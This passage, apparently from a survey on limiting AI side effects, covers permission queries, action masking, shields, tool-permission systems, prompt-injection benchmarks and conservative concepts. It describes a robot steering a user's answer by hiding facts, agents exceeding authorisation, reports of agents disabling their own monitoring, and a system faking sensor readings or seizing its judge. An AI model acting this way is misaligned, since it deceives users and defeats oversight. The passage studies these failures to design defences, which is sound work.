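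Suppose the user will put up with one interruption, covering at most *k* features. The robot judges a possible query by its worst-case regret, meaning the most it could lose by asking this instead of the best other query of the same size. To find the worst case, it imagines an adversary who picks a route that changes at most *k* unknown features, and supposes that the user would permit those changes and no others. The regret is then the difference between that route and the best one open to the robot after the user's answer:

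*MR(q) = max over routes p of [ V(p) − V(best route changing only features in both q and p) ]*

Here *V* is the value of a route, which in the house is minus its number of steps.

With *k* = 2, the robot asks about the carpet and door 2, because that pair has the lowest worst-case regret. In the worst case, the user would allow it to open the door and move box 1 but not to dirty the carpet. The robot gets permission only for the door and takes 18 steps, whereas asking about box 1 and the door would have let it take 12, so the regret is 6. If it asked about box 1 and door 2 instead, the worst case would be a user who minds everything except a dirty carpet. The robot would then take 30 steps when it could have taken 8, a regret of 22. Every other pair without the carpet also has a worst-case regret of 22, and the carpet with either box has 18.

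The algorithm finds this pair without evaluating all six. Suppose it starts with the two boxes. The adversary picks the carpet route, for a regret of 22, and the algorithm adds the carpet to its pool of candidate features. It can now rule out every other pair without the carpet, since that route would give each of them a regret of at least 22. Next it tries the carpet and box 1. The adversary picks the route past box 1, for a regret of 18, and the algorithm adds door 2 to the pool. The carpet and box 2 would have a regret of at least 18 on that route, so the algorithm rules out this pair too. That leaves the carpet and door 2, with a regret of 6. The adversary's route for this pair contains no feature from outside the pool, and the algorithm stops after three evaluations. Zhang and colleagues prove that neither limiting the search to the pool nor ruling out pairs in this way can make the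 algorithm miss the best query.

### The 2018 experiments

The experiment tested the algorithm in 1,500 trials, using simulated rooms of six by six squares. Each room had ten carpets in random positions and a switch in the corner opposite the robot. The robot received no penalty for crossing a carpet and a random penalty of up to 1 for crossing a bare square, so it preferred carpets. Two edges of the room were left bare to guarantee one safe path.

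The algorithm always found a query as good as the one found by exhaustive search. The running time of exhaustive search grew so fast that the researchers reported it only for queries of up to three features. A greedy rule, which builds a query from the features an adversary would exploit most, was faster and nearly as good for small queries. The gap was widest with four questions and all ten carpets relevant, which allows 210 possible queries. In a three-carpet example on Zhang and colleagues' slides, the worst-case regret is 10 for a poorly chosen pair and 1 for the best pair.

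A poorly chosen question wastes the user's time but doesn't make the robot less safe, because the plan the robot carries out must still satisfy the constraint. Designers can therefore use rough approximations to choose questions, as long as they don't approximate the constraint.

### When no safe route is known

The regret method assumes that the robot has a safe policy to improve on. Without the invented detour, every route in the house would change something the robot doesn't know it may change. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), the robot asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. It starts with a probability that each feature is free, and tries to ask as few questions as possible.

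In this version of the house, the robot can't walk around the boxes. To prove the task possible, it needs either a yes about the carpet or yeses about both door 2 and one of the boxes. To prove the task impossible, it needs at least one no on every route, for example about the carpet and door 2. A good question makes progress towards both proofs, since the robot doesn't know in advance which one it can complete.

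One of the paper's examples has two routes. Both change feature 1, but one also changes feature 2 and the other also changes feature 3. Feature 1 is free to change with probability 0.5, and the other two with probability 0.6 each. Asking about feature 1 first takes 1.7 questions on average, because both routes change that feature and half the time the user says no, so the robot can stop asking. An obvious strategy is to pick the route most likely to be allowed and ask first about the feature on it that is most likely to be free, which is feature 2 or 3, but this takes 2.24 questions on average.

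In rooms with 10 to 14 carpets and 200 trials per setting, the researchers' two rules for choosing questions came close to the optimum and beat the simpler alternatives. The average number of questions was roughly between one and a half and three. With 14 carpets, computing the optimal question took 41 seconds, while the two rules took far less time. In a ten-by-ten room with 40 carpets, the robot searched for routes for five seconds and then chose from what it had found. The better of the two rules still did best overall, though rules that needed less computation could be competitive when nearly all the carpets were free or nearly all were locked.

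### What the features leave out

When a commenter asked Turner how his own whitelist compared with the 2018 method, Turner said he liked the method's guarantee that the agent obeys the list, but objected that designers have to list every possible side effect in advance. He also doubted that the features would carry over to a real house, where permission to open an interior door might not settle what a robot may do with a door that is ajar, or closed but unlocked. His own agent only needs to divide the world into objects, and he again saw its soft penalty as an advantage over a strict ban.

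He added that his method works when outcomes are uncertain and that he couldn't immediately see how to extend theirs to such cases. The 2020 paper partly addresses this by capping the expected time in forbidden states instead of requiring it to be zero. The objection about enumeration is harder to answer. Zhang and colleagues mention a robot that scares the cat, but if the cat's fright isn't among the features, the robot will never ask about it.

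They also assume that permissions are independent, so a robot could combine changes the user allowed separately into an outcome the user wouldn't allow. In one of their examples, interior doors may stay open as long as the exterior doors are closed. A user asked about each door separately might agree to each being open, and the robot could then open both and let the cat out.

The constraint also applies to the state of the house, no matter who changed it. A visitor who moves a box puts the robot in a forbidden state, so a robot that foresaw this would have to stop the visitor. This is the clinginess Turner describes, except that it comes from a ban instead of a penalty. Zhang and colleagues avoid it by assuming that only the robot changes anything.

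In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a robot learns a penalty for side effects instead of keeping a table of free and locked features. It chooses which situations to ask about and what kind of feedback to request, such as approval or correction of an action. A classifier extends the answers to situations the robot hasn't asked about. But the robot starts by assuming that none of its actions has side effects, rather than treating the unknown as locked, so it may do damage wherever the classifier is wrong. Anand and Saisubramanian also assume that people's feedback is immediate and accurate.

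### How many questions safety takes

An agent that keeps meeting new situations may never run out of questions, unlike the robot with its finite list of features. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can either act or ask a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each step carries some chance of irreparable harm, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of its chances at each step. If the agent has a 99.9% chance of avoiding harm at each step, its chance of avoiding it over 1,000 steps is about 37%.

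They prove that, in the worst case, an agent must keep asking at a constant rate or it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. This holds even though the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly right for similar ones. If the mentor's behaviour comes from a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are recoverable, both the rate of asking and the extra risk compared with the mentor can fall towards zero. Whether a real person's judgements about side effects form such a class is an open question.

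In the discussion under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Christiano argued that consulting people on every medium- or long-term decision would quickly become impractical. People might need AI help to answer, and those AI systems would have questions of their own. He preferred an agent that predicts what a person would say and asks only occasionally. The reply was that predicting people well enough might be much harder than getting an agent to avoid unnecessary effects and report the large ones.

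### Steering the answer

In Zhang and colleagues' model, the user's answers are fixed and each question has only one form, so the robot can't gain by influencing the answers, but outside the model it can. Suppose door 2 is locked and a plainly worded question about the carpet has a 50% chance of a yes. The robot then expects to take 19 steps, the average of 8 and 30. Not mentioning that the carpet is an antique might raise the chance of a yes to 90%, which would reduce the expected number of steps to 10.2. The whitelist gives the robot no reason to be candid, because it would still have permission for everything it changes. In *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky argues that this incentive exists by default in any AI whose goals involve its users.

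Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse a similar problem in which a child asks one parent for career advice and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Being a banker is worth 10 to the child and being a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. They call such a process riggable, because the agent's actions change what it can expect to learn. A robot that asks permission in a house with one relaxed resident and one careful one can also choose whom to ask. They also define a stronger requirement, that learning be uninfluenceable, which means that the answer depends only on facts outside the agent's control. This would hold if both parents were certain to give the same answer.

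*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also describes one way to achieve this, in which the agent acts on the answer it would have received if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the house, this could be the resident's answer to a standard question that includes the facts about the carpet. The robot then gains nothing by wording its question more cleverly, but it has to estimate an answer the resident never gave.

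### Do current agents ask?

Language-model agents have no table of locked features and mostly have to judge for themselves when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking about them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the facts, but 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. Asking everything at the outset, as the 2018 robot does, would not have helped much, because Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps when it had to ask before exploring the database, down from 61%.

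Those questions were about missing facts. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separately tested whether models ask for permission, using 156 scenarios such as moving a file to the bin or deleting it permanently. All ten models asked less often when they had to do the task themselves than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% when judging to 4.2% when acting. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear. But when a written rule settled what to do, the three models tested on this followed it with at least 97% accuracy, which favours explicit lists over leaving the decision to the agent.

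However, a list that locks everything unmentioned may be stricter than people want. In 8 of 12 scenarios where the user had not requested an action, most of Pochampally's three student annotators would have let the agent go ahead. But allowing anything not explicitly prohibited can let through actions the user has not authorised. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that automatic checkers in three coding agents approved 54 to 93% of actions the user had not authorised. In 132 of the 143 cases, nothing in the request or the tools' output had explicitly prohibited the action.

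## Lists of permitted actions and tools

The last two sections covered permitted changes to the world. Designers can instead list permitted actions, which a program can check without predicting their effects. In each state *s*, the agent may choose only from a subset *L(s)* of its actions. The list can vary with the state. For example, a robot could be allowed to push things in an empty corridor but not in the room with the vase.

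### Removing actions before the choice

A learned policy usually gives every action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The most common conversion, softmax, gives an action with score *z* a probability proportional to *e^z*. Suppose a robot scores pushing at 2, turning at 1 and waiting at 0. It pushes with probability 0.67, turns with probability 0.24 and waits with probability 0.09. Action masking removes the forbidden actions before this conversion, in practice by replacing their scores with a huge negative number. If pushing is masked, the robot turns with probability 0.73 and waits with probability 0.27.

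Designers could instead leave every action available and penalise the forbidden ones. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) compared penalties with masking for actions that were invalid in the agent's environment. Masking continued to work well as the number of invalid actions grew, while agents trained with penalties sometimes struggled to find even their first reward. The paper also showed that the usual method of adjusting a policy towards higher reward still applies with masking, because the mask is a differentiable function of the scores the policy gives to actions.

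Penalties can also discourage valid actions. According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), an agent that learns to avoid an action where it is invalid also becomes less likely to take it in states it hasn't visited, including those where it is valid. This happens because the network uses the same internal features for many states. A robot penalized for pushing near vases might become less likely to push boxes.

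An agent never tries an action that a mask blocks, so training gives it no reason to avoid that action, and the protection lasts only while the mask is on. Somebody also has to write the mask. In a game, the rules determine which moves are invalid, but for an agent working in a house, a person has to decide which actions to block.

### Ten actions and 10²⁰ plans

Suppose a robot chooses one of ten permitted actions at each of twenty steps. A person can review the ten actions in an afternoon, but the robot can combine them into 10²⁰ plans. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about 3,200 years to check them all. If only one plan in a trillion were harmful, 100 million plans would still be harmful, and the robot may find some of them as it searches for high scores.

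For example, an office assistant may move a meeting by up to 15 minutes without asking, because few people mind so small a change. A user asks it to find a time for a two o'clock meeting that also suits one more colleague, who is free at five. The assistant moves the meeting by 15 minutes twelve times. Each move was permitted, but two people who have to collect their children can no longer come.

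Reviewing pairs of actions would not have revealed the problem, because two moves shift the meeting by only half an hour. The designers could measure the 15 minutes from the meeting's original time. The software would then have to store that time, and the rule would apply to the state of the calendar as well as to each action.

### Shields

A shield applies this idea to every sequence of actions at once. Designers specify which states are forbidden, and a program works out from which other states the agent can avoid them for ever. *S*₀ is the set of all states that are not forbidden. The program then repeats one step:

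*S*ₖ₊₁ = the states in *S*ₖ from which some permitted action leads only to states in *S*ₖ

Each repetition can only remove states, so with a finite number of states the process must stop. The remaining states form the largest set the agent can be sure of staying inside. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) likewise defines a safe state as one from which the agent has a strategy that keeps it safe whatever the environment does. The shield blocks any action that could take the agent out of the set.

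Suppose a robot is rolling straight towards a vase. Its state is its speed, from 0 to 3 squares per step, and the number of free squares in front of it. At each step it raises its speed by 1, keeps it the same or lowers it by 1, and then moves as many squares as its new speed. It breaks the vase if that speed is greater than the number of free squares.

The first repetition removes the states in which even braking breaks the vase at once. These are speed 2 with no free squares, and speed 3 with zero or one. The second removes speed 3 with two free squares, because braking takes the robot two squares forward and leaves it at speed 2 with no free squares. The third removes nothing, so the calculation ends.

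Suppose the robot is moving at speed 2 with five free squares ahead. If it sped up to speed 3, it would move three squares and have two left. The vase would still be whole, so a check for immediate damage would allow the action. But the robot could no longer stop in time, so the shield blocks speeding up. The robot may still keep its speed or brake. Because the program found the largest safe set, the shield blocks only actions that, according to the model, would leave the robot unable to stay safe.

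*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield that can act either before or after the agent chooses an action. Before the choice, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions, which works like a mask. After the choice, it replaces the action only if it is unsafe.

Both versions need a model of the world that covers every state relevant to safety and every result an action could have. The model can be much coarser than reality; for the robot above, it needed only a distance and a speed. But the shield's guarantee doesn't hold in hazardous conditions that the model omits, such as wet floors.

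A shield that guards against every possible mishap can make the robot useless. If the brakes can fail on any step, they could fail on every step, so the robot is safe only when standing still and the shield never lets it move. A shield based on probabilities avoids this by allowing some risk. If the brakes fail independently 1% of the time, a robot at speed 1 with three free squares ahead hits the vase only after four failures in a row, which has a probability of one in 100 million. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach for an agent crossing slippery ground beside lava. The software computes the lowest achievable probability of ever entering the lava, and users choose how much risk the shield should accept.

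In that system, a single command generates the model from the code of the simulated world, and the computer works out the shield once, before training. Nobody has such code for a house or an office. The number of states is also a problem. A world with 20 yes-or-no features has about a million states, and one with 100 has about 10³⁰. Designers of agents that use email and files have therefore mostly gone back to lists of actions, and some have added a limited memory of what the agent has done.

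### What a tool rule contains

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are functions such as "send an email" or "read a file". Each call has arguments, such as an email's recipient and text. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a particular tool when the arguments meet certain conditions, and specifies what happens to a blocked call. One rule might allow the agent to send a Slack message if the recipient is Alice.

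Progent checks the rules that forbid tool calls before the rules that allow them. If no rule matches, it refuses the call. After a refusal, it can stop the agent, refer the decision to the user or send the agent an error message. It normally sends the message, which contains the reason for the refusal and an instruction to try something else.

Few users would write such rules for every task, so a language model writes them from the user's request. In the paper's example, Alice asks the agent to carry out a to-do list she has emailed. The first set of rules allows only a search for that email. The list requires the agent to send a summary of recent emails over Slack, which needs three more tools, so the model proposes a wider set. Once the agent has looked up Alice's Slack name, the model proposes a narrower set that allows messages only to her.

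A separate program compares each proposed change to the rules with the current rules. It accepts the change automatically only if every call the new rules allow is already allowed. Any other change needs a person's approval. The program makes the comparison by logical proof, so a persuasive email can't influence the result, though it might still persuade the person who approves the other changes.

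### Measured protection

Researchers mostly test these rules with prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the agent will read. These tests show how well the rules protect users when the agent is no longer working for them. AgentDojo, the most common benchmark, has 97 everyday tasks involving email, banking, travel and Slack. Shi and colleagues found that attacks on a GPT-4o agent succeeded 39.9% of the time without rules and 1.0% with them, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

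The 1.0% result came from approving every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. Leaving the first set of rules unchanged gave 2.5%, and careful human approval gave 0%. Only 6% of the changes to the rules widened permissions, so the approver had few decisions to make.

However, these figures exclude two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Shi and colleagues treat such attacks as outside Progent's scope because the attacks need no permission beyond what the task requires. We count them as leaks here because the user gets the wrong hotel even though the agent obeys every rule. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on the rules being correct and complete, and that writing them by hand is error-prone.

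Rules that check one call at a time also miss combinations of calls that together do something forbidden. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a report and later asks to send the report to the auditor. Such rules would allow this, because the agent may send files and the auditor is an approved recipient, even though the report contains the full rows the agent copied several steps earlier.

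In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, one model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out which tools to call. A second model reads emails and documents but can't call tools. The software that runs the program labels each piece of data with its origin and checks the labels at every call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a plain permission to send email would also allow an email full of sensitive data, whereas CaMeL can block that email because of where the data came from.

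*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google whose rules cover the order of tool calls as well as their content. Suppose a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week. A list of permitted tools would have to include "show transactions" and "send money", which would let the agent send any amount to anybody. A condition written in advance can't prevent this, because nobody has looked up the recipient yet. Sapien can require the agent to read the transactions first, and then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount listed in them.

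The researchers compared Sapien with a plain list of permitted tools that a model wrote for each task. They used AgentDojo and Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks with over 600 tools. To test security, they assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, and checked whether the rules left any way to reach the attacker's goal.

| | No rules | List of tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
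| Tasks lost on AgentDojo, out of 97 | – | 0–2 | 1–5 |
| Attacks ruled out on AgentDojo | 0% | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Attacks ruled out on Toolathlon | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Average time per Toolathlon task | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

The ranges cover four models, and the Toolathlon figures are for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The list of tools does much worse on Toolathlon because the attacks there misuse tools that the task needs, which the list therefore has to permit.

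More than 80% of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out depended on meaning, usually on what the agent wrote in a file or message. A rule can limit who receives a summary, but an ordinary program can't check whether the summary is accurate. Sapien can ask another language model to check, but in the test, every such check was counted as one the attacker could fool, so the real protection may be somewhat better than the results suggest.

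### What the rules cost

The three systems reduce task success by different amounts. Progent and Sapien let the agent choose its next step and try again after a refusal. On Toolathlon, the agent recovered from 84% of Sapien's refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, it found a permitted call after only 31% of refusals, mostly because the refused call was the payment or email the task was about. Some refusals came from rules that were too literal. In one case, the rule required "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

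The plain list of tools sometimes caused more task failures than Sapien's detailed rules. A model that can only allow or block a whole tool may block email as too risky, and a task that requires a reply then fails. Tiffany and colleagues found that Sapien could allow email in such cases because it could also restrict the recipient.

CaMeL completes fewer tasks and uses more tokens, the units of text that a model processes, because it fixes the plan before the agent has seen any data. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) cites the original results as a drop of several points in task success and 2.8 times as many tokens. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured a larger loss on 112 professional tasks that one agent divides among four others. CaMeL reduced success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points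 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had switched off CaMeL's rules about data, so the whole loss came from separating the planner from the data. The planner has to write a program that handles a tool's output without having seen any. It could do this reasonably well only after the researchers added the output format to every tool's description.

Companies also restrict agents through the operating system, as they do other programs. Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks with administrator rights removed, network access limited to an approved list and most of the file system read-only. Every agent solved fewer tasks and cost more to run. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, while its costs rose by 21%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its costs rose by 167%.

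Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible because they required something the restrictions forbade. These tasks can account for at most 7.9 percentage points of any agent's drop in score, so Claude Sonnet 5 must also have failed tasks that were still possible. For 32 other tasks, the benchmark's standard solution no longer worked, but the researchers found another that did. The agents weren't told about the restrictions and discovered them only when a command failed. In most of the extra failures, the agent ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer, and telling agents the rules in advance might have prevented some of these.

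### When one tool can do almost anything

The length of a list is a poor guide to how much it allows. For example, a list might have only two entries, "read the calendar" and "run a Python program". A program can read and delete files, send data over the network and start other programs, so the second entry allows most of what a longer list would have left out. There are about 10¹⁹⁸ possible texts of 100 characters, compared with 10²⁰ plans for the robot with ten actions. Most of these texts aren't working programs, but there are still too many working ones for anyone to review.

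Conditions on arguments do little to restrict a code interpreter. A rule can compare the recipient of a payment with a name, but the argument of an interpreter is a whole program, and it is much harder to find out what a program will do. For this reason, Tiffany and colleagues blocked the general Python tool in all their Toolathlon tests, even for the agent without rules, and made Sapien's rules specify which terminal commands an agent could use. Their results therefore apply to agents with narrow tools. The same rules would give less protection to an agent that needs an interpreter.

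According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users of its coding agent had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing every command. Individual approvals can be just as broad. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

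An operating-system sandbox handles this better, since it restricts what a program can reach however the program is written. In Davidovich and colleagues' test, the restrictions also applied to any further program the agent started. Rules like these limit where the agent can do damage, but it can still change or delete anything inside the permitted folder.

### People as the check

When no rule settles a case, the agent usually asks the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and a later article from the company reports 97%. These figures alone don't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if one in 100 were dangerous.

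Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If an agent proposed three such commands and a reviewer had an independent 13.6% chance of catching each one, the chance of stopping all three would be about 0.25%.

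The testers may have been less careful than developers are with their own work, because they had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check. But other studies describe the same habit. In a survey of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Software developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. A system that treats repeated approval as a sign of trust would therefore give the most freedom to agents whose users are most tired of being asked.

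Whether people approve unsafe requests depends partly on what the request shows. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge requests like the one to send the auditor a report. Half of the requests were unsafe. When volunteers saw a short description of the next action, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact arguments reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 33%. The rate was 24% when the request gave the same facts but also described what the action would amount to, for example that the attachment contained material from the raw invoice rows.

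The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance, but the overall improvement from the first is large. The typical decision also took longer, rising from 16 seconds to 33. Even with the best version, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they approved slightly fewer of the safe ones than before. Hossain and colleagues also used their tracking software to block actions automatically. For one agent, this reduced the share of unsafe actions carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%.

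Users could also decide what to allow in advance, before they are tired. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who were not software professionals. One group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. All participants then supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested.

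People with standing rules blocked those seven actions 20 percentage points less often than people who were asked to approve each action separately. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and the rules could hardly protect them. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group. It isn't clear why they approved more than the people without rules, because the conditions differed in several ways.

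*Options, Not Clicks* had more success with a system that let users give a lasting permission for a particular folder or type of recipient, instead of for a whole tool. People gave lasting permissions 3.5 times as often as they did with the ordinary request, and each permission covered much less.

A model can also review the agent's actions. In Anthropic's experiment, its automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, while blocking only 0.4% of ordinary actions. The checkers described in the previous section did far worse on actions that users had not authorised, so the result depends heavily on the test.

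In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model recognised the danger but wrongly took something the user said as consent. Agents make the same mistake. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) covers a report of agents that read routine instructions as permission. Anthropic says its check doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

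Users are more likely to review requests for approval carefully when there are fewer of them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox reduced requests by 84%. Some systems ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single actions. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a user may just want the work done differently, but they suggest that people read a plan before they answer.

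## Keeping plans to kinds of action people have demonstrated

Somebody has to write or at least approve the lists described so far. An agent could instead learn from recordings of people doing the task, and keep to plans whose steps resemble what those people did. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a resemblance.

### Three rules for four numbers

In Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines that somebody has a set of numbers in mind and answers questions about it. The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in the set, while 4, 14 and 28 are not. Several rules fit these answers:

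| Rule | How many numbers it admits |
|---|---|
| Odd numbers | infinitely many |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

"Odd numbers" is the simplest rule, but it also admits −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which are otherwise unlike the examples. An agent searching for the best-scoring member of the set could easily end up with a number like that. "Only these four" avoids such mistakes, but the agent can then never use a number nobody has shown it. Yudkowsky wants a rule that is simple enough to cover new cases and otherwise as narrow as possible, which he calls a conservative concept. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is an example.

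He also suggested "primes from 3 to 19", which admits seven numbers. A commenter doubted that this was any simpler than listing the four examples, because the learner would first need a definition of a prime. So how simple a rule is depends on the concepts the learner already has.

Taylor et al. (2016) describe the same two failures with screwdrivers. A system sees 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make a screwdriver. If its concept is too simple, it may make an extremely tiny one, because that is cheaper to make. If its concept is as narrow as possible, it may report that it can't make any, because it can't copy one of the 10,000 exactly. They leave open whether a natural kind of concept exists between these extremes.

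### The burrito problem

Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. The designers show it five burritos and five other things. The simplest rule separating the two groups doesn't exclude poison, because none of the other things was poisonous. If the designers add a burrito containing botulinum toxin and label it as bad, the AI might use ricin instead, and if they add ricin too, it might use radioactive iodine. A narrow rule drawn around the five good burritos could exclude all three poisons even if nobody had thought of them, as long as the rule covers what burritos are made of and not just their shape.

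Conservative planning applies the same idea to how the AI makes the burrito. The AI buys ingredients and cooks them, as people do, instead of assembling the burrito with nanomachines. Yudkowsky also imagines a computer game in which an agent watches people run around and then has to move a box across a room. The agent can fly, but a conservative plan keeps it on the ground. If flying would have been harmless, this limits the agent's capability unnecessarily.

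He saw this partly as a backup for other safeguards. If a penalty on side effects had a loophole, for example, an AI told to paint cars might plan to take stars apart to make more cars and paint. A conservative planner would avoid that step because nobody has ever done anything like it.

### Causes and appearances

A poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one, so Yudkowsky wants the AI to draw its boundary around the burritos that caused the camera images, rather than around the images. The AI likewise has to judge plans by more than the movements involved, because a robot shaking rat poison over the rice makes the same movements as a cook adding salt.

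Taylor et al. discuss how a system might learn to make this distinction. In their example, a system has to put a sandwich in a room, and it judges its success by a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when they see food. The system could hold a photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera, put a rock on the scale and trick the person into pressing the button. Every reading would then match those from a real sandwich, but moving the camera would reveal the photograph. Taylor et al. therefore suggest that the system compare situations by features that predict what it would observe later.

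This fails if the system connects itself to a simulated world in which all later observations match too. Taylor et al. suggest that the system also consider how a situation came about, since just before it entered the simulation, it could still have looked and found no sandwich.

### Flagging unfamiliar steps

Sometimes no familiar plan will work, or every familiar plan has worse side effects than an unfamiliar one. In another version of Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI plans more freely but shows any unfamiliar step to a person before acting. If most steps are familiar, the person has few to check. But the person may still approve a dangerous step, as most of Anthropic's testers did.

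*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner in a very similar position, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant first described in 1984. The learner sees only acceptable examples, but may ask whether any other case is acceptable. It must find a rule that admits nothing unacceptable and still covers nearly all the acceptable cases it is likely to meet.

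They prove that a learner can learn more concepts if it can ask questions. Suppose each burrito is a point on a chart of salt against temperature, and a straight line separates the acceptable ones from the rest. No learner can reliably find a good enough rule from acceptable examples alone. A learner that can ask questions draws a triangle around all its examples and asks whether the three corners are acceptable. If they are, so is everything inside, because a straight line can't cut off part of a triangle without cutting off a corner. The learner may have to try several triangles, but at least one will pass.

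Other simple concepts cannot be learned even when the learner can ask questions. Suppose every recipe is safe except possibly one. With 100 optional ingredients there are about 10³⁰ recipes, so a learner that has seen thousands of safe recipes and asked about thousands more may still not have checked the poisonous one. It must either reject nearly all the safe recipes or risk accepting the poisonous one. Flagging therefore works only if dangerous cases have something in common that the learner can discover with a manageable number of questions.

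### Christiano's objections

In the Arbital discussion, Christiano asked why the AI shouldn't just imitate people making burritos. He thought a conservative agent would still be at a significant disadvantage to one that could use any method, so it seemed more natural to improve imitation first. Taylor et al. give a reason to doubt that imitation would be easier. To imitate an engineer designing a new kind of jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than the engineering.

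Christiano also suggested that the AI consider everything "burrito" might mean and make the object most likely to be one. Yudkowsky replied that this object could still be an extreme case. If the AI had seen fresh burritos labelled as good and stale ones as bad, it might be most confident about something far fresher than any real burrito. It might also learn how people classify burritos and produce a weird object that made them certain it was one. He accepted that an AI that considered enough hypotheses might be conservative anyway.

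Christiano (2016) then distinguished two cases. In the first, the designers hope that the AI will extend their examples as they intended, and he felt "hopeless" about that. In the second, they have a process that can identify a burrito given enough time, and worry only that the AI will make mistakes. If that process determines the AI's reward, the AI can score well by making things that are definitely burritos. So if "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, the AI will learn it without any special work on conservatism.

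Yudkowsky thought it looked much simpler to generalise cautiously from sample burritos than to define a judge that could recognise every poison. He also asked what would stop the AI from seizing control of the judge or using a poison that the judge's makers hadn't heard of. Christiano answered that it depended on how powerful the judge had to be. If the judge examines only one burrito in 100, it can use 50 times as much computing power on that burrito as the AI used to make it, and the total computing power used rises by only half. He thought such a judge would probably be powerful enough, but he called finding a strategy that lets it win the biggest open problem for his approach.

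### Measuring resemblance

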